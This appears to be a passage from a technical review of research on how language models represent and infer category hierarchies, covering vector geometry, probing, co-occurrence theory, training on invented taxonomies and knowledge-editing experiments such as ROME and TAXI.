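They tested this on Gemma 2B, an open Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. First they centered and rescaled the output vectors so the vocabulary spread equally in all directions. For each category in WordNet, they collected every word below it in the hierarchy, so the list for "animal" included the list for "mammal". This gave 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. They estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words, choosing a vector that gave those words similar values and separated them from the rest of the vocabulary.

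The researchers held out the other 30 percent of the words to test whether the vector applied to the category in general. Members should score 1 and non-members 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0, so the result depends on which word has which vector. But the lists contain plurals and capitalized forms, so a category's vector could have been estimated from "dog" and tested on "dogs". The comparison with random words is also an easy test, because it shows that bird words differ from the vocabulary as a whole but doesn't show whether they differ from mammal words.

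The method works only for words that are a single token, one of the pieces into which a model divides text. Many common words are one token, but names such as "Babe Ruth" take several. Each output vector belongs to one token, so "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player" have no single vector. A token's output vector is also the same in every sentence, so the method can't show anything that a model computes from context.

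Next, the researchers calculated how adding the difference between two general categories to the activation would change the probabilities. The table gives the average change in the log odds between words from the two categories, with the standard deviation over pairs of words.

| Difference added | Change in the same contrast | Change in a narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
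| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile against a mammal hardly change on average, but a standard deviation of 1.22 means that for many individual pairs they rise or fall by a factor of about three. Some of the agreement with the theory also follows from the method, because the researchers chose the "animal" vector to give all animal words similar values. They could calculate these changes from the output vectors alone, without running the model on any text. The table therefore describes the geometry of Gemma's vocabulary but doesn't show whether Gemma's layers ever add such a vector.

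The main prediction was that a parent's vector would be perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. Park and colleagues measured this with the cosine of the angle, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, but it was also close to 0 after they shuffled the output vectors. This happened because the words for "mammal" are all among the words for "animal", and that overlap brings the cosine close to 0 whatever the words mean. The researchers therefore re-estimated each vector from a separate random sample of 70 percent of its words. The cosine then stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

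Another control replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine was far from 0. This would happen in almost any model, because subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length gives a difference that points partly away from that vector, with a cosine of about −0.7.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique of the workshop version of the study, reports that the same perpendicularity appears "practically everywhere", even where it shouldn't. The test with separate samples answers part of this objection. But most of the difference between 0 and −0.2 probably arises because words left out when estimating "animal" still score as animals, which the study had already shown. The study is good evidence that Gemma's output vectors group words by category at many levels of generality, but weaker evidence that the model has a special arrangement for hierarchies.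 The results for Llama 3 were similar.

### From child to parent inside the layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, removed the restriction to single tokens by using activations from the middle layers. Their hierarchies cover five domains:

- locations, such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia
- people, such as Lionel Messi, soccer player, athlete
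- organizations, such as Toyota, automotive company, company
- organisms, such as dolphin, cetacean, mammal
- research topics and the fields they belong to

Only the organisms form a strict taxonomy. Messi is an instance of a soccer player, and Osaka is a part of Japan rather than a kind of it, so much of this is knowledge about entities.

The researchers assumed that a model gets from a child to its parent by roughly the same calculation for every child at a given level:

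parent ≈ W × child + **b**

Here "child" is the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in one layer, and "parent" is the activation for "Japan" in a later layer. W is a matrix and **b** a vector, unrelated to those in the softmax formula. To find W, they took eight examples, measured how small changes to the child's activation affected the parent's, and averaged the results. They did this separately for each domain and level, because the step from city to country may differ from the step from country to region.

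They then ran the calculation backwards, using the activation for "Japan" to compute a vector that the activations for things in Japan should resemble. To classify Osaka, they picked the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with Osaka's activation. They call this method linear hierarchical encoding.

Training and test items came from different branches of each hierarchy. For locations, the researchers learned the map from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing what French cities have in common. Under a similar condition, the performance of the small network that Ravichander and colleagues trained on BERT's vectors had dropped almost to chance.

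A second score measures whether the vectors affect the model's answers. The researchers subtracted the old parent's vector from the child's activation, added a new parent's vector, and counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change from baseball player to soccer player succeeded for Hank Aaron, but the change from basketball player to tennis player failed for LeBron James. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of items that the method classified correctly, followed by the percentage of successful changes.

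| Model | Locations | Topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76 / 63 | 69 / 14 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70 / 65 | 53 / 12 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77 / 55 | 62 / 19 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 76 / 55 | 58 / 12 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 |

The percentages in the table cover only items that all four models had already answered correctly, so they don't measure how much the models know. Before the experiment, each model answered a multiple-choice question about every item, and the researchers dropped the items it got wrong. For Llama 3.1, this left 25,037 of the 27,971 places at the lowest level, but only 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics. An accuracy of 53 percent on research topics therefore means that the map recovered about half of what the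 model could answer correctly.

The model may encode some of the other half in a way that no linear map can recover. But the map also had a harder task than the model, because it had to choose among all the parents at a level, while the multiple-choice questions listed only about five. Two simpler methods did worse on Llama 3.1 in every domain. Averaging the activations of a parent's known children got between 29 and 47 percent right, and a standard linear classifier got between 36 and 72 percent, even though it had seen some of the test items in training.

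Reading a parent from the activations was much easier than changing the model's answer, especially for research topics and for the largest model. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations Qwen3 14B uses for its predictions may not be linear. The difference was greatest when a map trained on one domain was applied to another. In Llama 3.1, such a map often still found the right parents, but edits based on it mostly failed, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. Belinkov warned that a probe can read information the model does not use.

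Within a domain, the edits give evidence that the models use the category information, which Park and colleagues' calculation could not provide. The edits replace one parent category with another, so they complement the swaps that Rodriguez and colleagues used to study inheritance, which transferred information about whether one category contains another. The scores worked best when the researchers limited the maps to between 150 and 250 dimensions, out of the 3,072 to 5,120 in the activations. These dimensions overlapped less between domains than within them, so the models don't seem to represent "is a kind of" in the same way across all domains.

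Sakata and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. They measured the shape of each set of vectors by how its points join into clusters and loops as the distance allowed between neighbors grows. The average difference in shape was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. But the hierarchy vectors went through the backward calculation, averaging and rescaling to a common length, while the vectors for ordinary nouns came straight from the model. This shared processing could account for part of the similarity between hierarchies.

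### A hierarchy from word counts

Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) show that this alone can produce vectors arranged like the hierarchy. They propose this as a simpler explanation for perpendicular refinements than the model having learned a special way to handle categories.

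Their measure of co-occurrence compares how often two words appear together, P_ij, with how often they would do so by chance, P_i P_j:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The measure is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of links between the words in a simplified version of WordNet:

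f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d)

A category and its immediate parent appear together 80 percent more often than chance (f is about 0.57). Two categories with the same parent appear together 18 percent more often than chance (f is 0.17), and categories four links apart 1.4 percent more often.

Word2vec's vectors follow almost directly from a table of these values, because each dimension corresponds to one of the table's principal components. Each component gives every word a number, and words with opposite signs lie on opposite sides of that dimension. A component's eigenvalue measures how much the vectors vary along it, so the components with the largest eigenvalues determine the broad layout.

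Nava and Wyart's example is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. If we use only the four words at the bottom, a simplification that is not in their paper, we can do the calculation by hand. "Flower" and "tree" are two links apart, as are "bird" and "fish", and each plant is four links from each animal.

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
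|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

A pattern of numbers is a component if multiplying the table by it returns the same pattern scaled by a factor, called the eigenvalue. For example, one pattern has +1 for the plants and −1 for the animals. With this pattern, the row for "flower" gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11. The row for "tree" gives the same result, and the rows for the animals give −2.11, so the pattern is a component with an eigenvalue of about 2.11. The other components work in the same way.

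| Component | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1.80 |

The largest component has the same sign for all four words. The next largest separates plants from animals, and the rest separate the words within each group. Flower and tree tend to appear together, which raises the eigenvalue of the component that groups them as plants and lowers the eigenvalue of the one that separates them. Including "plant", "animal" and "organism" keeps the same order but widens the gaps, with eigenvalues of about 3.47, 2.71, 1.80 and 1.80 for the first four components.

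Nava and Wyart prove that larger trees of this kind split in the same order, from coarse to fine, provided each category has two subcategories and co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. The proof doesn't require the exact exponential formula. To test the prediction, they sampled up to 5,000 trees per starting word from WordNet, each with three levels below the top, and compared the leading components of the real vectors with the predicted ones. They left out ambiguous words and words that Gemma's tokenizer splits into several tokens.

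For word2vec, the components matched the theory much better than when the researchers shuffled the words, both for concrete categories such as "organism" and for abstract ones such as "cognition". The output vectors of Gemma 2B also matched much better than the shuffled baseline, which is more surprising because the theory was made for word2vec and doesn't cover how a language model learns. The sampled trees are neater than WordNet, where "bird" has many subcategories rather than two. The test therefore shows that the pattern is common, but not how well it describes the full hierarchy.

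Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' perpendicularity test on artificial vectors, computed from the formula for f(d) without a language model. The difference between child and parent was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, so a model can show this geometry without a mechanism devoted to hierarchies. The theory would also explain why word2vec did so well at picking hypernyms from nine options and at recovering people's broad categories, since those divisions should be among its largest components.

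### How a misleading cue can be a source

Earlier tests treated co-occurrence as a source of error, and Peng and colleagues filtered COPEN's similarity items to work against it. The same statistic could still give a model its hierarchy, because co-occurrence can be informative over many pairs of words even when it is unreliable for single pairs.

Nava and Wyart's formula describes an average, and their theory includes a separate term for each pair's deviation from that average. Birds sit in trees, so texts may well mention "bird" and "tree" together more often than the distance between them predicts. If the pair's value in the table were 0.30 instead of 0.014, it would exceed the 0.166 for bird and fish, and a model that based similarity on co-occurrence would rate a bird as more like a tree than like a fish.

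The hierarchy remains despite this error. Recalculating with the new value gives a second component with an eigenvalue of 2.02, on which flower scores 1, tree 0.43, bird −0.43 and fish −1. Tree and bird are closer together than before, but the component still separates the plants from the animals. Tree's link to flower and bird's link to fish are enough to keep the two groups separate, and in a larger vocabulary each word has many more such links.

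COPEN and the co-occurrence theory therefore concern different parts of the same data. A benchmark that selects items where association leads to the wrong answer will consist largely of exceptions, while the leading components reflect the pattern that remains after exceptions average out. So a model could have a well-organized vocabulary and still do badly on COPEN if it answered individual questions by association rather than by position in the hierarchy.

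This reconciles the findings but does not prove that language models get their hierarchies from co-occurrence. The theory shows that word counts would be enough to produce the geometry observed in output vectors. Language models also train on sentences such as "a robin is a bird", which could contribute to the same result, and Nava and Wyart did not change the training text to see whether the geometry changed. Researchers can control the text completely when they train a model on an invented taxonomy, as in *Latent Taxonomies*.

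The theory also explains only part of what a hierarchy involves. Co-occurrence, like closeness, has no direction, so it doesn't directly record which of two words is more general. Some components vary with a word's depth in the tree, which could help distinguish them. The theory also concerns one fixed vector per word, whereas Sakata and colleagues changed answers by editing activations the model had computed from context. The origin of the geometry doesn't settle whether the model uses it, and Nava and Wyart allow that an arrangement produced by word statistics may still be useful to a model.

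### Concepts defined by shared attributes

All of these studies define a category by its members or its position in a hierarchy. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that this leaves out what the members have in common. Xiong starts from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory in which a concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. "Bird" might have the attributes "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly", and "eagle" would add "can hunt".

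In Xiong's account, the directions in a model's vector space stand for attributes rather than categories. Each direction has a threshold that divides the space in two, with feathered things on one side, for example, and featherless things on the other. A concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. Adding an attribute makes the region smaller, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird".

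This leads to predictions that don't follow from giving each category a separate direction. Comparing the attributes of eagles and birds should be enough to work out that eagles are birds, without a learned map from child to parent. Categories inherit properties by definition, since anything inside the region for "bird" has all the attributes of birds. A concept can also lie inside several larger ones that don't contain each other, as a parrot can be both a bird and a pet, whereas each category in a tree has a single parent. Xiong proposes a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them both and a most specific one above them both. For "bird" and "pet", the concept below would be "pet bird".

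Real vectors rarely divide so cleanly, so Xiong uses a graded score for how far concept A falls under concept B:

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(B_m) σ(A_m) / Σ φ(B_m)

The sums run over all attributes m. A_m is the average value of A's vectors along the direction for attribute m, after rescaling A's values to a total length of 1. σ turns A_m into a number between 0 and 1, and φ gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in B. So A falls under B to the extent that A has the attributes that are strong in B.

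Unlike a distance, this score depends on the order of the two concepts. For example, with only two attributes, feathers and hunting, "bird" might have the values (1, 0) and "eagle" (0.71, 0.71). The score for eagles as birds is then 0.67, and for birds as eagles 0.62. The first score is higher, as it should be, but only slightly, partly because rescaling lowers the eagle's value for feathers once it has a second attribute.

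Xiong's graded rule for combining concepts fits the theory less well. By definition, a pet bird must have the attributes of both birds and pets, but the rule gives each attribute the smaller of the two concepts' values. If "bird" scored 1 for feathers and 0 for tameness, and "pet" the reverse, "pet bird" would score 0 on both. Taking the larger value seems to match the definition better.

Exceptions are a problem for any account of this kind. If flight is one of the attributes that define "bird", penguins fall outside the region, and if it isn't, the region doesn't represent whether birds usually fly. Graded scores reduce the problem, because a penguin's other attributes can still give it a high score as a bird.

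Xiong tested the hypothesis on five parts of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition) and reports that the models' vectors encode a lattice of concepts. WordNet doesn't list attributes, however, so he used GPT-4o to choose them and to label which objects have each one. He then judged the other models against these labels. If GPT-4o has learned the same false associations from text as the models under test, their agreement would count as success even where both are wrong.

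## Adding or changing category knowledge

When researchers test a finished model, they can't tell whether it inferred an answer or recalled it, because they didn't control its training data. COMPS dealt with this by putting invented words in the prompt. Researchers can also train a model on new knowledge, or change a fact it has already learned, and then see what else changes.

### Eight invented entities

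In *Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026), Sobotka and colleagues arranged eight invented entities in a tree. The entities form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four entities, and one group contains all eight. Each of these seven categories has two properties that all its members share, so members of a pair share six properties, members of the same group of four share at least four, and any two entities share at least two. The training text never names a category. Its sentences only link an entity to a property, as in "hodger gruffres branely", where every word is invented.

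The researchers then gave one entity, "bisder", an extra property, "chubbles bragely". The training text never mentions this property for the other member of its pair, "ruper". Each of the six remaining entities got an extra property of its own, such as "chubbles rourly". This allows three measurements:

- Memorization is the probability of "bragely" after "bisder chubbles", which the model has read.
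- Induction within a category is the probability of "bragely" after "ruper chubbles", which it has not read.
- Induction across categories is the average probability, after "ruper chubbles", of the words that belong to the other six entities, such as "rourly". The model has not read these combinations either.

The induction advantage compares the last two:

advantage = log p(bragely | ruper chubbles) − average of log p(other word | ruper chubbles)

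If "bragely" had a probability of 2 percent and each of the other words 0.5 percent, the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.4. The researchers averaged this advantage over 12 sentence patterns, 10 of which did not occur in training.

They taught the tree to models from two open families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). Both families' developers had published copies saved at many points during training, so the researchers could resume training from one of these with the original text. Training proceeds in batches, and the parameters are adjusted slightly after each. In each of 5,000 batches, the researchers added four passages about the invented entities to 28 ordinary ones. Three of the four passages covered all eight entities, so the names in a pair appeared together no more often than other names did. The models therefore couldn't learn the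 tree from the kind of co-occurrence that Nava and Wyart measured, only from which properties went with which name.

### What the models learned from the tree

Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B scored highest on memorization, then on induction within the category, and lowest on induction across categories. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between the two kinds of induction disappeared. So the models had extended the property of "bisder" to "ruper" because the two shared other properties, not because of an accident in the names. The result was the same with three sets of invented words.

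This is clear evidence that predicting the next word can be enough for a model to extend properties along categories that nobody has named. The success is modest, however, because "bragely" only has to be more probable than the alternatives. In Kassner and Schütze's artificial language, BERT had the harder task of getting the missing sentence right, and mostly failed. The "bragely" experiment also can't show whether models follow a taxonomy or similarity, since entities in the same category always have the most properties in common.

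The activations also matched the tree. The researchers took the activation at the end of each name in a middle layer and paired the entities so that the distances within pairs were as small as possible. They then paired the pairs the same way. This did not produce the right tree before the models were trained on the invented text. After training, it produced exactly the right tree for OLMo 2 1B and almost the right tree for Pythia 160M. The method always produces pairs and groups of four, so it could only show which entities belong where. But there are 315 ways to place eight entities in such a tree, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, even though the published trees come from one run per model.

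Within a few hundred batches after the invented sentences stopped, the models lost both the facts and the tendency to extend them, so the categories lasted no longer than the facts they came from.

The researchers also trained models with about a billion parameters on the shared properties alone and gave them the extra properties in sentences in the prompt. After a few of these sentences, the models extended a property to the other member of the pair. If the prompt grouped the entities differently from the training text, the models shifted to the prompt's grouping as the number of examples grew.

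### Why larger models generalized less

Models trained on more ordinary text before being given the tree generally showed a larger induction advantage. Larger models showed a smaller advantage, although all sizes were given the same invented text. This is surprising because larger models usually do better at most tasks.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest a trade-off between memorization and generalization. A large model may learn each statement separately so fast that representing what the entities have in common helps it little. A small model can't store all the separate statements as quickly, so it may be easier for it to use a shared representation for "bisder" and "ruper". As this explanation predicts, larger Pythia models memorized faster and generalized more slowly. Their memorization scores rose sooner, and their induction advantage over the first 1,000 batches was smaller.

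This evidence is consistent with the explanation that fast memorization causes weak generalization, but doesn't establish it. The models also differed in learning rate, which determines how much the parameters change after each batch, because each size kept the rate from its original training. The researchers used a single rate when comparing earlier and later copies of the same model. They acknowledge that larger models may simply need more exposures to the facts, and propose varying model size and the amount of data together.

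Another possible explanation for the larger models' small induction advantage, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that they had learned which properties are shared and which are not. The training text stated at least 5,000 times that "bisder" chubbles bragely and never that "ruper" does, although it stated all their shared properties for both. A careful reader might conclude that only "bisder" has this property. If this explanation is right, the larger models' categories might be as good as those of the small models. Recovering the tree from the largest models' activations would help test this, but the published trees are for the 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

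In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on one tree and then on a second, which used the same names but grouped them differently. The models gradually stopped extending properties along the first tree, and they learned the second less well than models that had never been trained on the first. The forgetting alone is weak evidence of interference, since models forget a tree anyway once its sentences are no longer in the training data. But the poorer learning suggests that traces of the old grouping continued to interfere.

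It is unclear how far these results apply to real categories. The tree has eight members and equal branches, with no exceptions such as penguins and no overlapping categories such as pets and birds. The models were trained on every fact in every batch, whereas real texts mention most facts rarely and irregularly. In early trials with fewer invented sentences, the models failed to memorize even the facts. Making the batches 32 times as large reduced the invented text from 2 to 4 percent of the total to about 0.1 percent. Pythia 160M still showed the same order of results, but more weakly and later. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier tree to weaken the effect without reversing it, but nobody has tested this.

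### Inheritance in a larger invented hierarchy

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether properties pass down from a category to its members, whereas the eight-entity experiment tested whether they spread from one member to another. The study replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a hierarchy of 110 real categories with invented ones, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". A model that learns that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony.

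The researchers wrote 2,200 short articles in these words. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the articles or put a large sample of them in its prompt. Gemini drew more correct conclusions when the articles were in the prompt, especially when it had to reverse a statement or combine two. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, so Gemini had to infer every other property from the parent. Putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped with these questions.

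Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers first had a model write out what followed from the articles and added these conclusions to the training text. It then often worked better than putting the original articles in the prompt. So the model could draw many of the conclusions from the articles but didn't do so during fine-tuning. The study used only one model, and the invented words may have made the task harder. In an early test, replacing the names in another set of questions with nonsense lowered the scores even when the facts were in the prompt.

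Some apparent inheritance may also be association. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained models from scratch on a similar hierarchy with 1,100 entities. If the training text omits "eagles have wings", a model can still choose "wings" because eagles occur with the same words as other birds. When the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy, this shortcut worked less well and the models did worse.

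### Telling a model that a Siamese is a dog

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) used it to move things from one category to another. One of their edits is "A Siamese is a kind of dog". If the model applies a category's properties to its members, it should then choose "bark" over "meow" as the sound a Siamese makes, even though the edit doesn't mention sounds.

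TAXI contains 976 category edits to animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments, with 9,168 multiple-choice questions about properties. Powell and colleagues tried three ways of editing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: fine-tuning it on a sentence stating the new category, putting the sentence in the prompt ("Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog"), and rank-one model editing (ROME).

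ROME changes one of the model's weight matrices, W. Let **k** be the vector that W receives at the end of the word "Siamese", and **v** an output that would lead the model to continue "A Siamese is a kind of" with "dog". The new matrix is

W_new = W + (**v** − W**k**)**r**ᵀ, with **r**ᵀ**k** = 1

Multiplying W_new by **k** gives exactly **v**. The method chooses **r** so that the outputs for other words change as little as possible.

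| Right answers (%) | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | Sentence in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on properties. On properties that should change, the unedited model scored below that because the old property was among the options. Fine-tuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly but raised its score on the changed properties only to the level of guessing. ROME did better, even though it failed to change the category in 22 percent of cases. If the model answered like the unedited one in those cases, it must have got about 51 percent right when the edit succeeded.

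People did much better, but the comparison favors them. Their instructions explained that if they imagined a parrot as a kind of fish, they should imagine it with scales. The model got no such explanation, so it might have taken the sentence to mean that a Siamese is an unusual dog that meows.

When the edit is in the prompt, a model could also answer correctly just by associating "dog" with "bark", whatever the sentence says about Siamese. The distractors in COMPS removed this shortcut. TAXI has no such distractors, so even correct answers are weak evidence of inheritance.

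### When facts about entities change

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about factual knowledge in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, then Prince should also become that person's sibling, and the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should have a new sibling too. Prince's mother should stay the same. The researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects.

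The evaluation counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so ignorance of the related facts doesn't explain the failures. ROME and two similar methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent correct across models. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on the first LLaMA model. The models usually applied an edit to another name for the same person, but often missed its logical consequences. After ROME edits, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J got 53.8 percent of these consequences right for random entities and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Popular entities have more related facts, which may make them harder to change consistently.

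Of 200 errors LLaMA made after ROME edits, only 20.5 percent repeated the old answer. Another 45 percent avoided answering, and the rest were wrong in some other way. A ripple effect can therefore fail because the edit damaged related knowledge, as well as because the edit was too local. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations within the model's vector space, which could carry an edit to facts it shouldn't affect.

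ROME's edits spread better in larger models, which seems to conflict with the results for the invented tree, but the two experiments measured different things. Cohen and colleagues tested conclusions that follow from facts the models had already learned, while Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models would extend a property to a similar entity. A larger model could be better at drawing those conclusions and still extend properties less often. Most of the larger models in the editing study also came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference.

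It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) checks edited models against rules, including one that derives a husband's nationality from his wife's citizenship. That rule is false for many couples, so a model that doesn't follow it may be right. The consequences are easier to agree on for categories, since people generally agree that dogs bark.

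### Changing what a category means

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) edited the categories themselves by giving each of 452 concepts the definition of another. For example, if "publisher" were redefined as a very tall building, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher. The table shows results for definitions taken from an unrelated part of the hierarchy. MEMIT, an extension of ROME, can edit many facts at once.

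| Model and method | New definition (%) | Definition when reworded (%) | Members that left the category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 91.8 | 71.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 90.9 | 77.9 | 35.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompt | 88.7 | 87.9 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 15.9 |

Fine-tuning was the best method for changing the definition, but it barely changed what the model counted as a member of the category. The first score measures only how well the model predicts each next word of the new definition, so the researchers also had GPT-4 judge definitions that Llama wrote freely, and fine-tuning again did best. A model can evidently state a definition without using it to decide what belongs to the category. Similarly, the models that defined a haiku correctly often failed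 to apply the definition.

The last column counts only members that leave the category. The researchers didn't check whether skyscrapers had become publishers. Victoria University Press might also leave the category if an edit merely damaged what the model had learned about the word "publisher", so the 35 percent for ROME and MEMIT may overstate how often the new definition was responsible.

Prompting worked well in TAXI but had little effect here. One likely reason is that TAXI's prompts were about the thing in the question, while the prompts here changed the meaning of a familiar word. When asked whether Victoria University Press is a publisher, a model may well use the ordinary meaning of "publisher" instead of the new one.

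*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to redefine one concept after another in Llama 2. After 100 edits, the model performed poorly on both the edited concepts and general tasks, although it had still done fairly well after 100 edits to facts.

### Whether the editing method is to blame

These failures don't necessarily mean that models store each fact separately. A model might pass properties down from "cat" to breeds it has read little about, but it has probably also read many times that Siamese cats meow. Changing the category would leave this second source of the answer in place, so the old property could survive even in a model that passes properties down. If so, edits should spread better for subjects that texts mention less. TAXI's rarer subjects appear about a tenth as often as its common ones in a large collection of text. After ROME edits, the model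 got 45 percent of the rarer subjects' changed properties right, compared with 40 percent for the common ones, which is a small difference in the expected direction.

The methods are also narrow by design. ROME changes what happens when the model reads "Siamese", but a question such as "One type of dog is a ___" doesn't contain that word. On such reversed questions, the model named the edited subject only 10 percent of the time after ROME and 5 percent after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a related difficulty with the concept "publisher" in Llama. The definition and the link between a publisher and its category depended most on somewhat different parts of the network, so a method that finds and edits the parts for the definition may miss those for the link.

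In all these experiments, how a fact enters a model strongly affects what the model infers from it. The eight invented entities formed categories after thousands of repetitions during ordinary training, while an edit inserts a single sentence into a trained model. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to compensate by working out the consequences first. If an edit gives Alice a new father, Carol, the method asks the model who Carol's spouse is and then edits Alice's mother to match. The model supplies the spouse's name, so it already had the knowledge that the first edit did not use.

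The editing method can't explain all of these results. Llama 2 got more than half of TAXI's changed properties wrong even when the change was stated in the prompt, which leaves the weights untouched, and Gemini had trouble with inheritance even when given the articles. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found a similar pattern with different editing methods. Edits at the top of a hierarchy affected lower levels more strongly than edits at the bottom affected higher ones, and the lowest level was usually the easiest to change. The paper attributes this to the structure of the knowledge rather than to any one method. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a concept's level in the hierarchy made little difference to whether its definition could be changed.

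It is also unclear whether a model should accept the edit at all. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) compares edited models with an ideal reasoner who revises beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and questions whether language models have beliefs that can be edited in this way. Someone who reads once that a Siamese is a dog, after reading thousands of times that it is a cat, should conclude that the sentence is wrong. An editing method makes the model repeat the sentence anyway. If the edited model still does not say that a Siamese barks, that may be the more reasonable response.
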